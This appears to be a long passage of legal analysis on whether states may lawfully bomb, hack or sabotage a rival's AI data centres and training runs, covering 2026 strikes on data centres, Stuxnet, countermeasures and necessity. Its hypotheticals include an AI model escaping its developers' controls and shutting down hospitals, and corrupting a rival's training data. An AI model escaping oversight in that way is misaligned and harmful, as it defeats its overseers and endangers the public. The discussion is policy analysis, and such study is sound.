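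B could use the same formula to justify striking A, by assigning the same tiny probability to A's own AI projects. The formula can also weigh against the strike it was meant to justify. If bombing B carried a one-in-1,000 chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people, the expected loss would be a million lives, 25 times the expected gain. The answer would depend on tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

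A defender of the argument could fairly reply that some researchers think extinction quite likely, and that a 30 per cent risk to everyone alive is far greater than one in 100,000. But this reply relies on the probability of extinction as well as the size of the stake. A would still have to prove that an attack was coming, that peaceful measures would fail and that bombing would work. If it could, the stake would justify very heavy force.

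### When a data centre is a military objective

The law of hostilities would apply from A's first bomb, so even if A had a lawful reason for fighting, not every building in B would be a lawful target. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that Iran started an international armed conflict with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain simply by bombarding them.

Under that law, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, defines these as objects that by their nature, location, purpose or use make "an effective contribution to military action". Destroying, capturing or neutralising the object must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. As customary law, the definition also binds states that are not party to the treaty, such as Iran, Israel and the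 United States. On the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian.

A data centre that runs software for choosing targets would qualify, as would one training such software for B's army. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI helped the United States to identify, locate and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. But Just Security points out that past training is not enough. Once B has finished the model and moved the weights elsewhere, A cannot bomb the data centre for having trained it, although it may be able to if B is due to train its next military model there.

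Lawyers disagree about how certain an object's future military use must be before it becomes a lawful target. Just Security requires near-certainty and gives no weight to a mere contract between a cloud company and an army. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two West Point professors, argues that a contract can be enough to show what the enemy intends, and that exceptionally powerful computers may qualify because of what an army could do with them. On that view, most frontier AI data centres would be potential targets in a war between major powers. *Dual-Purpose Objects* warns against presuming that such sites are lawful targets. But almost any advanced computer could be useful to an army, so a test based on capability would greatly weaken the presumption that an object is civilian when its status is in doubt.

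In the reckless case, A could have a good claim of self-defence but no lawful target. A ministry training a model to find cures for cancer contributes nothing to military action, so its data centre is a civilian object, however dangerous the model may be. Roscini accepts that the law of self-defence might sometimes allow force against a civilian object if this were essential to stop an attack, but the law of hostilities would still forbid it. A might argue that an AI shutting down its hospitals is a hostile force and the data centre is its base. However, "military action" ordinarily means the operations of armed forces, and nobody in B would be fighting. The same problem arises in the private-developer case unless B's armed forces use the company's computers.

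Copies also make it harder to assess military advantage. The Lieber Institute article argues that destroying a server may offer no definite military advantage if the same information exists elsewhere. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says instead that lawyers must assess the advantage without regard to such backups. Just Security argues that hitting one of several sites still gives a definite advantage, but a small one that can justify only a little harm to civilians.

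The middle position seems most sensible for AI. Destroying one copy of the weights achieves almost nothing if B has others, but destroying thousands of scarce chips would reduce what B's forces could do with any copy.

### The attacks of 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, possibly by a drone that hit something nearby. UNIDIR calls these the first documented attacks of their kind. According to Just Security, Iranian state television said Iran had struck the sites to find out how they were helping enemy forces and intelligence services.

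That is not a lawful reason, as Just Security observes, because an attacker must establish what a building is used for before bombing it. Amazon supplies cloud services to the American armed forces, but no public evidence showed that those forces were using these sites. If no armed force was using the sites or almost certain to use them, the attacks were unlawful.

Both sides in that war seem to have struck data centres. Georgia Tech mentions a report that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit one belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on 11 March. On 31 March Iranian state media announced that Iran would target American companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and a drone reportedly hit another Amazon site in Bahrain the next day. SMEX cites civil society reports of at least two strikes on data centres in Tehran, one on a site linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.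 If the Guard was using that site for its operations, the strike had a much stronger legal basis than an attack on an ordinary bank's computers.

In Ukraine, Russia struck first. From late September it damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (2026), from Russian state media, reports the Russian Defence Ministry's claim that one site processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that two others provided those forces with high-speed internet.

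If the intelligence claim was true, that data centre was a military objective. The claim about internet access is weaker. The Digital Economic Security Lab notes that Ukrainian soldiers use the internet to keep in touch with their families and reportedly for some tactical communications. Only the tactical communications contribute to military action. It is unclear from the ministry's joke about a "digital detox" which use it meant.

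Ukraine answered with the strikes on Yandex, which hit Sasovo on 8 October, the Kaluga region on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. President Volodymyr Zelensky said, "We hit back. I can't give you all the details." *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the attacks as part of a wider campaign to undermine Russia's economy by hitting infrastructure that its largest businesses need.

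Neither retaliation nor economic damage is enough to make a data centre a lawful target. Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Zelensky had offered a better kind of justification earlier in the year for attacks on Russian warehouses, saying that they were supplying parts for drones, as Just Security reported in July. If that was true, the warehouses were lawful targets. He may have had similar information about Yandex and kept it secret. The law requires an attacker to have adequate grounds before it strikes, but not to publish them.

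*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications that both countries gave. According to *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России* (Koleda, 2026), an article for the partisan Russian outlet ANNA News, Milanovic and Schmitt think the Ukrainian strikes may have broken the law of hostilities because Ukraine had not shown that the sites had a military use. That is a credible reading of Ukraine's public case, though ANNA News has an obvious interest in stressing Ukrainian violations over Russian ones.

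Russia invaded Ukraine, so Ukraine's right of self-defence is as clear as any state's could be. Roscini accepts that a victim of a full-scale invasion may strike far inside the aggressor's territory. Yet Ukraine must still justify each target separately, and A, whose claim of self-defence is much weaker, would have to do the same.

### Civilian services, staff and precautions

Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) traces this to the volume of data from modern sensors, which armies cannot process on their own servers. Lawyers call such a site "dual-use", but the law has no intermediate category. If the site's military use meets the definition of a military objective, the whole building becomes one. Even then, the attacker may not attack if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage it expects. Unlike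 proportionality in self-defence, this rule applies to each attack and specifically protects civilians.

When judging proportionality, the United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of a building that is itself a lawful target, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does. If a tenth of B's data centre trained a military model and the rest served banks and a hospital, the American view would let A ignore the destroyed bank servers, but A would still have to consider the people inside and the buildings next door. On the ICRC's view, A must also count the bank servers and perhaps the data on them, though lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object" that the law protects.

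Foreseeable effects elsewhere count towards proportionality if they lead to death, injury or physical damage. The Yandex outages reached taxi apps, digital wallets and glucose monitors. ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026) reports that people in Kazakhstan, Belarus and Armenia also lost access to taxis or banking. Inconvenience such as a missed taxi does not count, but harm to a diabetic patient from a failed monitor would count if Ukraine could have foreseen it. An attacker can rarely predict such effects in full, because cloud companies do not publish what each building hosts. Even if A knew a great deal about the training run at a frontier AI data centre, it might know almost nothing about the other customers.

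The engineers and technicians are normally civilians. UNIDIR notes that they lose their protection if they take a direct part in hostilities, and leaves open whether operating a dual-use data centre could amount to that. Someone who maintains the cooling system resembles a worker in an arms factory, whom most lawyers regard as a civilian, while someone who directs a cyberattack on A's networks is taking a direct part. A may bomb a military objective with civilian staff inside, but it must count their expected deaths and take feasible steps to reduce them, such as striking at night or hitting a transformer outside the building. In the ICRC's view, A must also consider whether it could disable only the servers that the military uses.

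An attacker must give effective warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A warning would let the night shift leave but would also give B time to copy the weights. If surprise were essential to the raid, A could probably rely on the exception, and the technicians would have no chance to leave before the attack.

B must also take feasible precautions to protect its civilians from attack, which may mean keeping military computing out of buildings that serve hospitals and banks. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians in war. According to Just Security, South Korea built a separate data centre for its defence ministry, and civilian services were unaffected when North Korea attacked that centre in 2017. Separation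 is harder for frontier AI because armies want the same scarce chips as everyone else, and Israel argues that commercial clouds give it computing power it could not otherwise obtain. Even if B mixes military and civilian computing, A must still take its own precautions.

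## Cyber sabotage: force, intervention or breach of sovereignty?

A government that feared a rival's AI project would probably try to disrupt its computers covertly before it considered bombing them, because a cyber operation is easier to deny and less likely to kill people. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the data centres that run important AI systems as increasingly attractive targets for espionage, cyberattack, sabotage and military strikes.

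International law has no general ban on hacking another country's computers, so lawyers ask whether an operation breaks one of three rules. The gravest breach is a use of force under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. A prohibited intervention is less grave, and means coercing another state in a matter it may decide for itself. A violation of sovereignty is the least grave, and is roughly an intrusion on another state's territory without its consent, even without coercion. A single operation can break all three rules. The classification matters because A needs to claim self-defence or have the Security Council's authority only if its operation is a use of force.

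### When a cyber operation counts as force

Governments mostly judge cyber operations by their effects. If an operation does the kind of damage a bomb would do, they treat it as a use of force. In 2012, the United States gave examples that included causing a meltdown at a nuclear plant and opening a dam above a populated area. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a page from NATO's cyber defence centre, collects this and other official statements.

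The statements differ on whether an operation that causes no physical damage can be a use of force. Italy said in 2021 that treating a mere loss of functionality as force was controversial, although it saw an argument for doing so because modern societies depend on computers. The Netherlands does not rule out that very serious economic harm could qualify. France would also consider who carried out the operation, how far it intruded and what it targeted. According to CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, penetrating military systems to weaken French defences could be a use of force even without physical damage. On that view, A might use force against B merely by disabling a training run belonging to B's defence ministry.

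The Charter's drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, which counts against these wider readings. Cuba takes the narrowest position. It told a UN meeting in July 2026 that cyber action is not an armed attack because it lacks the physical characteristics of one, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

Most states distinguish a use of force from an armed attack, which is graver and permits self-defence. Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu of the NATO centre identify the United States as the exception in their survey of allied positions, which ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises. If B damaged American data centres badly enough for the operation to count as force, the United States would claim a right to respond with force, while many of its allies would first ask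 whether the damage was grave enough to be an armed attack.

### Stuxnet

The closest precedent for sabotaging an AI project is Stuxnet, malicious software that came to light in 2010. It attacked the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant and, by common estimates, destroyed about a thousand. Many people believe the United States and Israel were responsible, but neither has acknowledged it. Salon's *Stuxnet attack was "act of force," say NATO researchers* (2013) gives an estimate that the attack set Iran's nuclear programme back three years. But Iran replaced the broken centrifuges, and some analysts think the delay was much shorter.

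The *Tallinn Manual*, written by legal experts at the invitation of a NATO centre, is the best-known guide to the law on cyber operations. Its lead author, Michael Schmitt, told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force. SecurityWeek quotes their reasoning that, at a minimum, any cyber operation that harmed people or damaged objects was a use of force. Stuxnet met this test because it made centrifuges tear themselves apart. Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an "Act of Force" Against Iran* (2013) reports that the experts were divided over whether the damage was severe enough to count as an armed attack. If it was not, Iran had no right to use force in return.

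The manual is not law, and no state has formally called Stuxnet a use of force. Brazil observed in 2021 that no state was known to have claimed that any cyberattack had broken the ban on the use of force. Iran had reasons to keep quiet. A formal accusation would have required it to name a culprit and produce evidence, shown how deeply the intruders had penetrated a secret programme, and raised expectations of a military response. Other governments may have wanted to keep the rule vague because they carry out cyber operations themselves.

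This silence leaves little state practice to support the experts' view, but it does not show that Stuxnet was lawful. The general positions that governments have published suggest that Stuxnet was a use of force. The United States, for example, said in 2021 that cyber activities causing "significant destruction" would likely qualify as one.

Stuxnet also spread to computers that had nothing to do with Natanz. In an International Law Blog article on AI and causation, Marques treats such spreading as foreseeable, so A could be responsible for damage in countries outside its dispute with B.

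### Coercion in matters a state may decide

In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that an intervention is prohibited if it uses coercion on a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Lawyers call these matters the state's *domaine réservé*. They seem to include whether to develop advanced AI, and how fast, unless B has accepted a limit by treaty. A could answer that B is not free to endanger its neighbours, because every state must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory (the duty of due diligence). This answer is strongest in the reckless case, but states have not agreed on a standard for safe training runs that A could accuse B of ignoring.

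Governments also define coercion differently. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024) suggests that it could mean compelling a state "to involuntarily pursue or forego a course of action". Suella Braverman, then British Attorney General, proposed a broader test in her 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*. She said an operation could be coercive if it deprived a state of its "freedom of control" over such a matter, even if nobody could identify a particular act the state had been forced to do or give up. Her examples included stopping hospital computers, cutting power to homes and schools, and disrupting the networks a state uses to conduct monetary policy. New Zealand told the UN meeting in July 2026 that the threshold remained "less settled".

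The choice between these tests is particularly important for covert sabotage. Suppose A secretly spoils B's model and B blames its own engineers. B has not changed its policy, so on a strict reading of the narrower test, A has not compelled B to do anything. Braverman's test is met because B has lost control of a national project, even though it doesn't know this. Her approach is more convincing here, because the narrower test would let a state make its sabotage lawful by hiding it well.

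### Whether sovereignty is a rule of its own

Britain holds that an operation below the level of prohibited intervention does not break international law merely because it enters another country's networks. In a 2018 speech quoted by Just Security, Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, said that sovereignty was a fundamental principle but that no specific rule against violating it in cyberspace could be derived from it. Braverman repeated the argument in 2022, saying that any ban on state conduct must be clearly established and that the law should leave room for the legitimate cyber activity that constantly crosses borders.

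France takes nearly the opposite view. Its 2019 statement calls any cyberattack by another state on French digital systems a breach of sovereignty. The African Union, which represents 55 states, goes at least as far. *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reproduces the Union's position that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on foreign territory is unlawful. The EU declaration also treats a violation of sovereignty as wrongful in itself, but refers to operations that infringe territorial integrity or interfere with governmental functions, so it may not cover minor intrusions.

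Lawfare calls the French position "purist" and contrasts it with France's own conduct. In 2019 French police removed malicious software from hundreds of thousands of infected computers, most of them abroad. The operation helped the computers' owners, but it would still breach a rule that forbids every unauthorised intrusion.

By July 2026 more than 100 states had published positions, individually or as a group, on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026). Members of the African Union and the European Union account for 82 of them, so Britain is in a clear minority, though it has some American support. Among NATO members, Kasper and Veersalu find that the disagreement matters little in practice at the extremes. Most allies would probably treat substantial physical harm as a violation and ignore negligible effects. They would judge operations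 between those extremes case by case, and most sabotage of AI projects would fall in that middle range.

### An argument for lawful sabotage

In *"Attacking" Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen (2023) apply these rules to competition over AI. They ask whether the United States could lawfully slow China's progress by corrupting the data used to train its AI systems. They chose data because China collects so much of it, and because small changes to it can greatly alter how a system behaves. They say they are not advocating such operations. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* carries a shorter version of their argument.

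They first rule out self-defence, because China's AI development is extremely unlikely to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack and so gives the United States no right to respond with force. In most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either, so it does not justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a wronged state may take to stop the wrong.

But in their view the United States would rarely need either justification. The vast majority of cyber operations, including corrupting data and many operations that disrupt their targets, are unlikely to amount to force. Imminence limits only the use of force, so debates over how imminent an attack must be "can quickly fall away".

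Of the remaining restraints, they discuss the rule against intervention most fully, and they give most weight to the outcome the United States intends. Corrupting the data may be coercive if the United States means to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. Whether the data are public or private may affect whether the matter falls within China's *domaine réservé*, but has little bearing on coercion. The result could also depend on where the data came from and how much they mattered at that stage of development. No rule forbids sabotage or espionage as such, so they conclude that a carefully designed operation could impede China's progress without breaking international law.

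Corn and Jensen's point about force is sound for most operations on data, and it removes A's greatest difficulty, since A would not have to prove that B was about to attack or that its own analysts' forecast was right. The conclusion that the operation could be entirely lawful is much less secure, because if the African Union is right about sovereignty, A breaks the law as soon as it enters B's systems. Corn and Jensen also mention a long history of peacetime sabotage, including doctored software that the United States supplied to the Soviet Union in the 1980s. But states usually deny such operations, so this history is little evidence of whether governments think them lawful.

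The more effective an operation is, the harder it is to keep lawful. If A did enough damage to stop B from becoming a leading AI power, it would look very much as though A had taken a national choice away from B. A smaller operation might not be coercive, but it might not slow B much either. A could argue that export bans also slow B down and are lawful, but an export ban only withholds A's own goods, whereas sabotage damages B's.

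### Four operations against an AI project

Suppose that A's intelligence service acts against B in peacetime and without B's consent. The likely classification depends mainly on what the operation does.

| Effect on B | Use of force? | Prohibited intervention? | Violation of sovereignty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copies the model's weights | No | Probably not | Disputed |
| A corrupts the training data | Usually not | Possibly | Probably, on the majority view |
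| A halts a training run for a week | Probably not | Likely for a national project | Probably, on the majority view |
| A physically destroys many chips | Yes | Probably | Yes, except on the British view |

Copying the weights is espionage, since B can still use the model. Most of the Tallinn experts think that spying violates sovereignty only if it causes harm on the target's territory. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that the African Union's statement has made that view very hard to defend. The United States and China agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage, but that was a political promise that did not cover spying for national security. Theft would not stop B's project, but A could study the stolen model to find out whether its fears were justified.

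If A corrupts the training data, the machines keep working but produce a worse model. Opinio Juris' *France’s Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) reports that the Tallinn experts could not agree whether an operation that affects only data violates sovereignty, and interprets the French statement as holding that it does. The operation could still become a use of force if B, unaware of the damage, used the model in a hospital or a power grid and people died in a way that A should have foreseen. In the reckless case, corrupting the data could be self-defeating, because it would make a system A already thought unsafe even less predictable.

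Halting a run for a week is harder to classify. B loses time and money but its equipment stays intact, so most governments would probably not call it force, though France might if the run were military. Braverman gave delaying another state's election as an example of coercion, and delaying a national AI programme is similar, though a week may be too short to matter. The claim of intervention is weaker if the developer is private, because one company's lost week hardly deprives B's government of control over its economy. Repeated halts could be classified differently, since under the EU declaration several cyber operations may together have effects comparable to a conventional use of force.

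Destroying chips is the closest of the four to Stuxnet. Under the Tallinn experts' test, A would be using force if it destroyed 10,000 chips worth $300 million, even if it injured nobody, and whether it used software or explosives. A would then need to show an actual or imminent armed attack, and the earlier difficulties with imminence would apply here too. It is less certain whether B could respond with force. The experts who disagreed about Stuxnet would probably disagree about this case as well, while the French statement says that "considerable physical or economic damage" can make a cyberattack an armed attack.

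A's good intentions would not alter these classifications. If A acted to protect everyone, including B's own people, by stopping a reckless project, it would still need a legal excuse for any rule it broke, such as a countermeasure or the plea of necessity.

### Secrecy and proof

A might well escape consequences. B would first have to discover the operation, and a failed training run can look like an engineering mistake. B would then have to establish who was behind it, and attackers can make an operation appear to come from another country. In court, B would have to prove A's responsibility. The United States failed to prove Iran's responsibility for the attack on the tanker in *Oil Platforms*. Cuba complained at the UN meeting that no multilateral body exists to determine impartially where a cyber incident came from.

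But an unlawful act by A is unlawful whether or not anyone finds out. The EU declaration says that an act can be legally attributable to a state without a public accusation, and France says that keeping quiet does not prevent it from asserting its right to respond. If B learned years later who had destroyed its chips, it could still demand compensation. As Braverman noted, A would also be responsible if it hired a ransomware gang and directed or controlled the gang's operations.

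Secrecy would also conflict with the duty to report self-defence to the Security Council. The ICJ said in the Nicaragua case that failing to report may suggest the state did not believe its own claim. If A destroyed B's chips and called this self-defence, it would have to disclose the operation or weaken its claim.

Like Israel's unacknowledged raid on Syria, hidden sabotage does little to change customary law. Brazil told the United Nations meeting that the absence of a formal protest cannot be interpreted as acceptance.

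## Countermeasures and the plea of necessity

International law excuses a breach of duty in a few situations, which the International Law Commission set out in its Articles on State Responsibility (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law. A state that sabotages a foreign AI project could try to justify the sabotage as a countermeasure against the other state's own unlawful act, or it could plead necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril but no wrongdoing by the other state.

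Suppose state A uses a cyber operation to halt a training run in state B for a week. The operation is too mild to be a use of force but breaks the rule against intervention, so A will need to excuse it as a countermeasure or plead necessity.

### Conditions for a countermeasure

Under Article 49, A may take countermeasures only against a state that has already broken a duty owed to A, and only to make that state end the breach and repair the damage. An honest mistake about whether B broke the law is no excuse, so if a court later found B's project lawful, A would be legally responsible for its operation against B.

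Before acting, A must call on B to comply, announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate. Under Article 52, A may skip the announcement and the offer when it needs to act urgently to preserve its rights, for example by freezing B's bank deposits before B can withdraw them. Some governments want a wider exception for cyber operations. Jeremy Wright said in his 2018 speech that Britain would not always be obliged to give notice when responding to a covert intrusion.

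That exception would let A keep its operation secret, but a countermeasure is supposed to put pressure on B. If B blames its own engineers for the lost week, A has obstructed B without giving it a reason to change its policy.

Countermeasures are also temporary. As far as possible, A should choose ones that it can reverse, and it should end them once B complies. Pausing a run is much easier to reverse than deleting the weights. A must also suspend its measures if B has ended the breach and the dispute is before a court that can bind them both.

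Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake, but the two need not match exactly. When France stopped Pan Am from moving Paris-bound passengers to a smaller aircraft in London, the United States ordered a halt to all Air France flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal accepted this in 1978, although the French stood to lose more money, because the dispute involved an important principle of air transport policy.

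Countermeasures must be proportionate, as the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) shows. Hungary had abandoned a system of locks and dams that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river. The Court found Hungary in breach, but held the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. B could argue from this judgment that, even if its safety rules are inadequate, A may not shut it out of an entire technology.

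Article 50 prohibits the threat or use of force, so A may not blow up a cooling plant as a countermeasure, however flagrant B's breach. A countermeasure against B also does not excuse what A does to other states. If B's developers rent chips in a third country and A disables them, A still wrongs that country.

A government might want software to respond to a hostile operation immediately, without waiting for legal advice. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, Stroppa concludes that the systems she studied could not tell whether an operation was unlawful and came from a state, or keep their response proportionate. She cautiously supports using them only for unfriendly acts that are lawful in any case.

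### The duty that B would have to break

In the rival case, A has little basis for a legal complaint, because under the Nicaragua judgment a military training run breaches no duty unless B has accepted a limit on it. If B threatened to attack with the finished system, that threat would be unlawful and A could respond with countermeasures.

In the other two cases A can appeal to B's duty of due diligence, which requires reasonable steps to prevent serious harm abroad. The duty goes back to a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farmland in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible. It said no state may let its territory be used to injure another by fumes if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is "clear and convincing".

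In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ stated the duty more broadly. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The Court held Albania responsible because it must have known of the mines and had given no warning, though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. It said that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that violate other countries' rights.

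These cases help A most when the developer is a private company. A can then complain of B's own failure to control the company, without having to attribute the company's conduct to B.

The International Court of Justice explained the duty in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A risk of significant harm is enough to trigger it. The Court measures the risk by the probability and severity of the harm combined, and requires more care as either increases. A state must have legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcing them, must regulate private as well as public operators, and must seek the scientific information it needs to judge the danger. It must also notify and consult other states. Richer states have to do more than poorer ones, and new knowledge can raise the standard for all. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*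 (Foster, 2025) sums up the result as a duty on states to do their utmost to mitigate climate change.

Much of this reasoning applies to AI. In the private-developer case, no regulator in B can halt a training run, and in the reckless case, too few people check the results. In either case, the government looks careless if the possible harm is as great as A believes, especially if it is rich enough to do better.

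But the Court was describing a duty to protect the environment, and an escaped AI could shut down hospitals without harming the environment. A would have to rely on the broader Corfu Channel principle, which covers what a state knowingly allows. Albania must have known about the mines in that case, but B may sincerely doubt that its model could escape. On climate change, the Court could also draw on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which it treated as the best available science. There is no comparable body of agreed findings about catastrophic risk from AI. Just Security says that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care in allowing others to develop AI agents on their territory.

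The standard of conduct is also vague, because states have not agreed how much testing a dangerous training run needs or when a developer must stop. B might satisfy the duty by creating a competent regulator that then lets the run continue. In that case A would have no breach to respond to, even if it thought the run might kill everyone.

A's most precise complaint may be about procedure. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken international law by failing to assess the environmental effects of a road before building it along a border river, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm. By analogy, B might be in breach if it started the run without assessing whether the model could escape. The natural remedy would be a proper assessment, so A could reasonably press for a pause while B carried one out. It would struggle to justify crippling B's research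 for years.

### Precaution and the right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* makes a more ambitious case that states already have a duty to regulate AI. It relies on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures to prevent harm that may be serious and irreversible. The paper treats this as a general principle of international law that has grown beyond environmental matters to cover any threat to humanity's existence. Combined with the human right to life, the principle would oblige states to act against the risk of extinction from AI now, before scientists agree on how large it is. As evidence that the risk is more than science fiction, the paper cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who answered thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

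This argument is attractive because it does not depend on how governments have treated AI so far. A general principle can apply to a new danger without separate state practice for each technology. The record on AI would not help, since according to the paper itself, neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI treaty directly addresses extinction.

The first obstacle is the legal status of the precautionary principle, and the paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. In 2010 the ICJ said, in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. A would therefore still have to prove that B had not complied with the principle.

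Human rights law raises a separate difficulty, because a state owes most of its human rights duties to people within its own jurisdiction. B's negligence may violate the rights of its own citizens without violating those of people in A. The UN Human Rights Committee and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights have been willing to extend protection to people abroad whom a state's activities foreseeably harm, but the European Court of Human Rights refused to do so in a 2024 climate case. The theory is weakest when applied to the two countries whose AI projects matter most, because China has signed but never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States reads that treaty as protecting only people on American territory.

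Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate, and precaution does not determine how strict the regulation must be. Precaution could also count against A, because A's interference might make an unstable system more dangerous.

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, the former State Department Legal Adviser Harold Koh and the lawyer Beatrice Walton (2026) treat technology executives' warnings as a reason for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. An urgent need for regulation does not show that B has already broken a rule, and executives may have commercial reasons for issuing such warnings. But the warnings are relevant to due diligence, because a government that has heard a developer describe its own product as a possible catastrophe can hardly claim that it had no reason to investigate.

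Together, these arguments make it plausible that a state must take reasonable care over AI that could do serious physical damage abroad, but they do not support a general duty not to build advanced AI. A's best case for countermeasures is against a government that has ignored specific evidence of danger and has no working system of control. A treaty with definite limits would make a breach much easier to prove.

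### States that are not directly injured

Under the Articles, any state can demand that B stop violating a duty owed to the international community as a whole. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, from an Australian law firm, reports that the ICJ put the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate in this category. If the duty of due diligence over catastrophic AI also belongs in it, even a country with no AI industry and no border with B could make the same demand.

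Whether that country could also take countermeasures is disputed. Article 54 provides only that states may take "lawful measures". The Commission chose that wording because it could not settle the question. It found the practice sparse and limited to a few mostly Western states. In 1981, for example, several of them suspended landing rights for Polish and Soviet airlines after the Polish government imposed martial law, ignoring the notice periods in their aviation treaties. In 1998, Britain grounded Yugoslav flights without giving the required year's notice, arguing that Slobodan Milošević's government had lost the right to insist on it because of his human rights record.

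Practice has grown since 2001. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, although they seldom called this a countermeasure. Estonia declared in 2019 that states may take countermeasures against cyber operations in support of an injured state, and France rejected the idea the same year. Canada said in 2022 that it did not yet see enough practice to establish such a right. The law seems to be moving towards Estonia's position, but the right is not yet clearly established.

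A might avoid the dispute by claiming to be injured itself. If B's recklessness endangers every country, A can say it is one of the victims and is not acting on anyone else's behalf. The argument is reasonable, but it would give the same standing to every other government, including those that only want to hold back a competitor.

### The plea of necessity

Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the plea as a defence for a state that can save an essential interest only by breaking a duty owed to another state that is in less peril. That other state may have done nothing wrong. Because such a defence is easy to abuse, Article 25 begins by prohibiting states from invoking necessity unless they meet every condition.

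To plead necessity, A must show that its act was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and that the act did not seriously impair an essential interest of B or of the international community. A cannot use the plea if it contributed substantially to the danger, or if the rule it broke excludes the plea. A successful plea suspends the duty only while the danger lasts, and A may still owe B compensation.

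Hungary relied on necessity in the Danube case, arguing that the dams threatened the region's ecology and Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice accepted that the plea exists in customary law and that protecting the natural environment can be an essential interest. It added that the state invoking the plea is not the only judge of whether it has met the conditions.

The Court allowed a longer time horizon than the law of self-defence does. A distant peril may count as imminent once the state has established that it is "certain and inevitable". But the Court found Hungary's fears too uncertain. It also found that Hungary had other ways to deal with the dangers and had helped to create the situation by its own conduct under the treaty.

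### Applying the plea to the reckless case

Suppose A's analysts estimate a 30 per cent chance that the science ministry's system will escape and cause a global disaster. A offers B help, B declines, and A halts the run for a week.

The survival of A's population is an essential interest, and the peril is grave. B would say that the peril is not imminent, because a 30 per cent chance is far from certain and inevitable. A can answer that a peril is by definition a risk, so it has to prove only that the risk exists. The ICJ gave this answer some support in 1997 by distinguishing a peril from actual damage, though it also said that the mere apprehension of a possible peril is not enough. The Commission similarly accepts that some uncertainty about the future does not defeat the plea, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

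A forecast alone would probably not meet that standard, because experts disagree so widely. Test results showing that earlier versions had repeatedly escaped from B's controls would be much better evidence. A could then point to a danger that already existed, even if nobody could predict the outcome.

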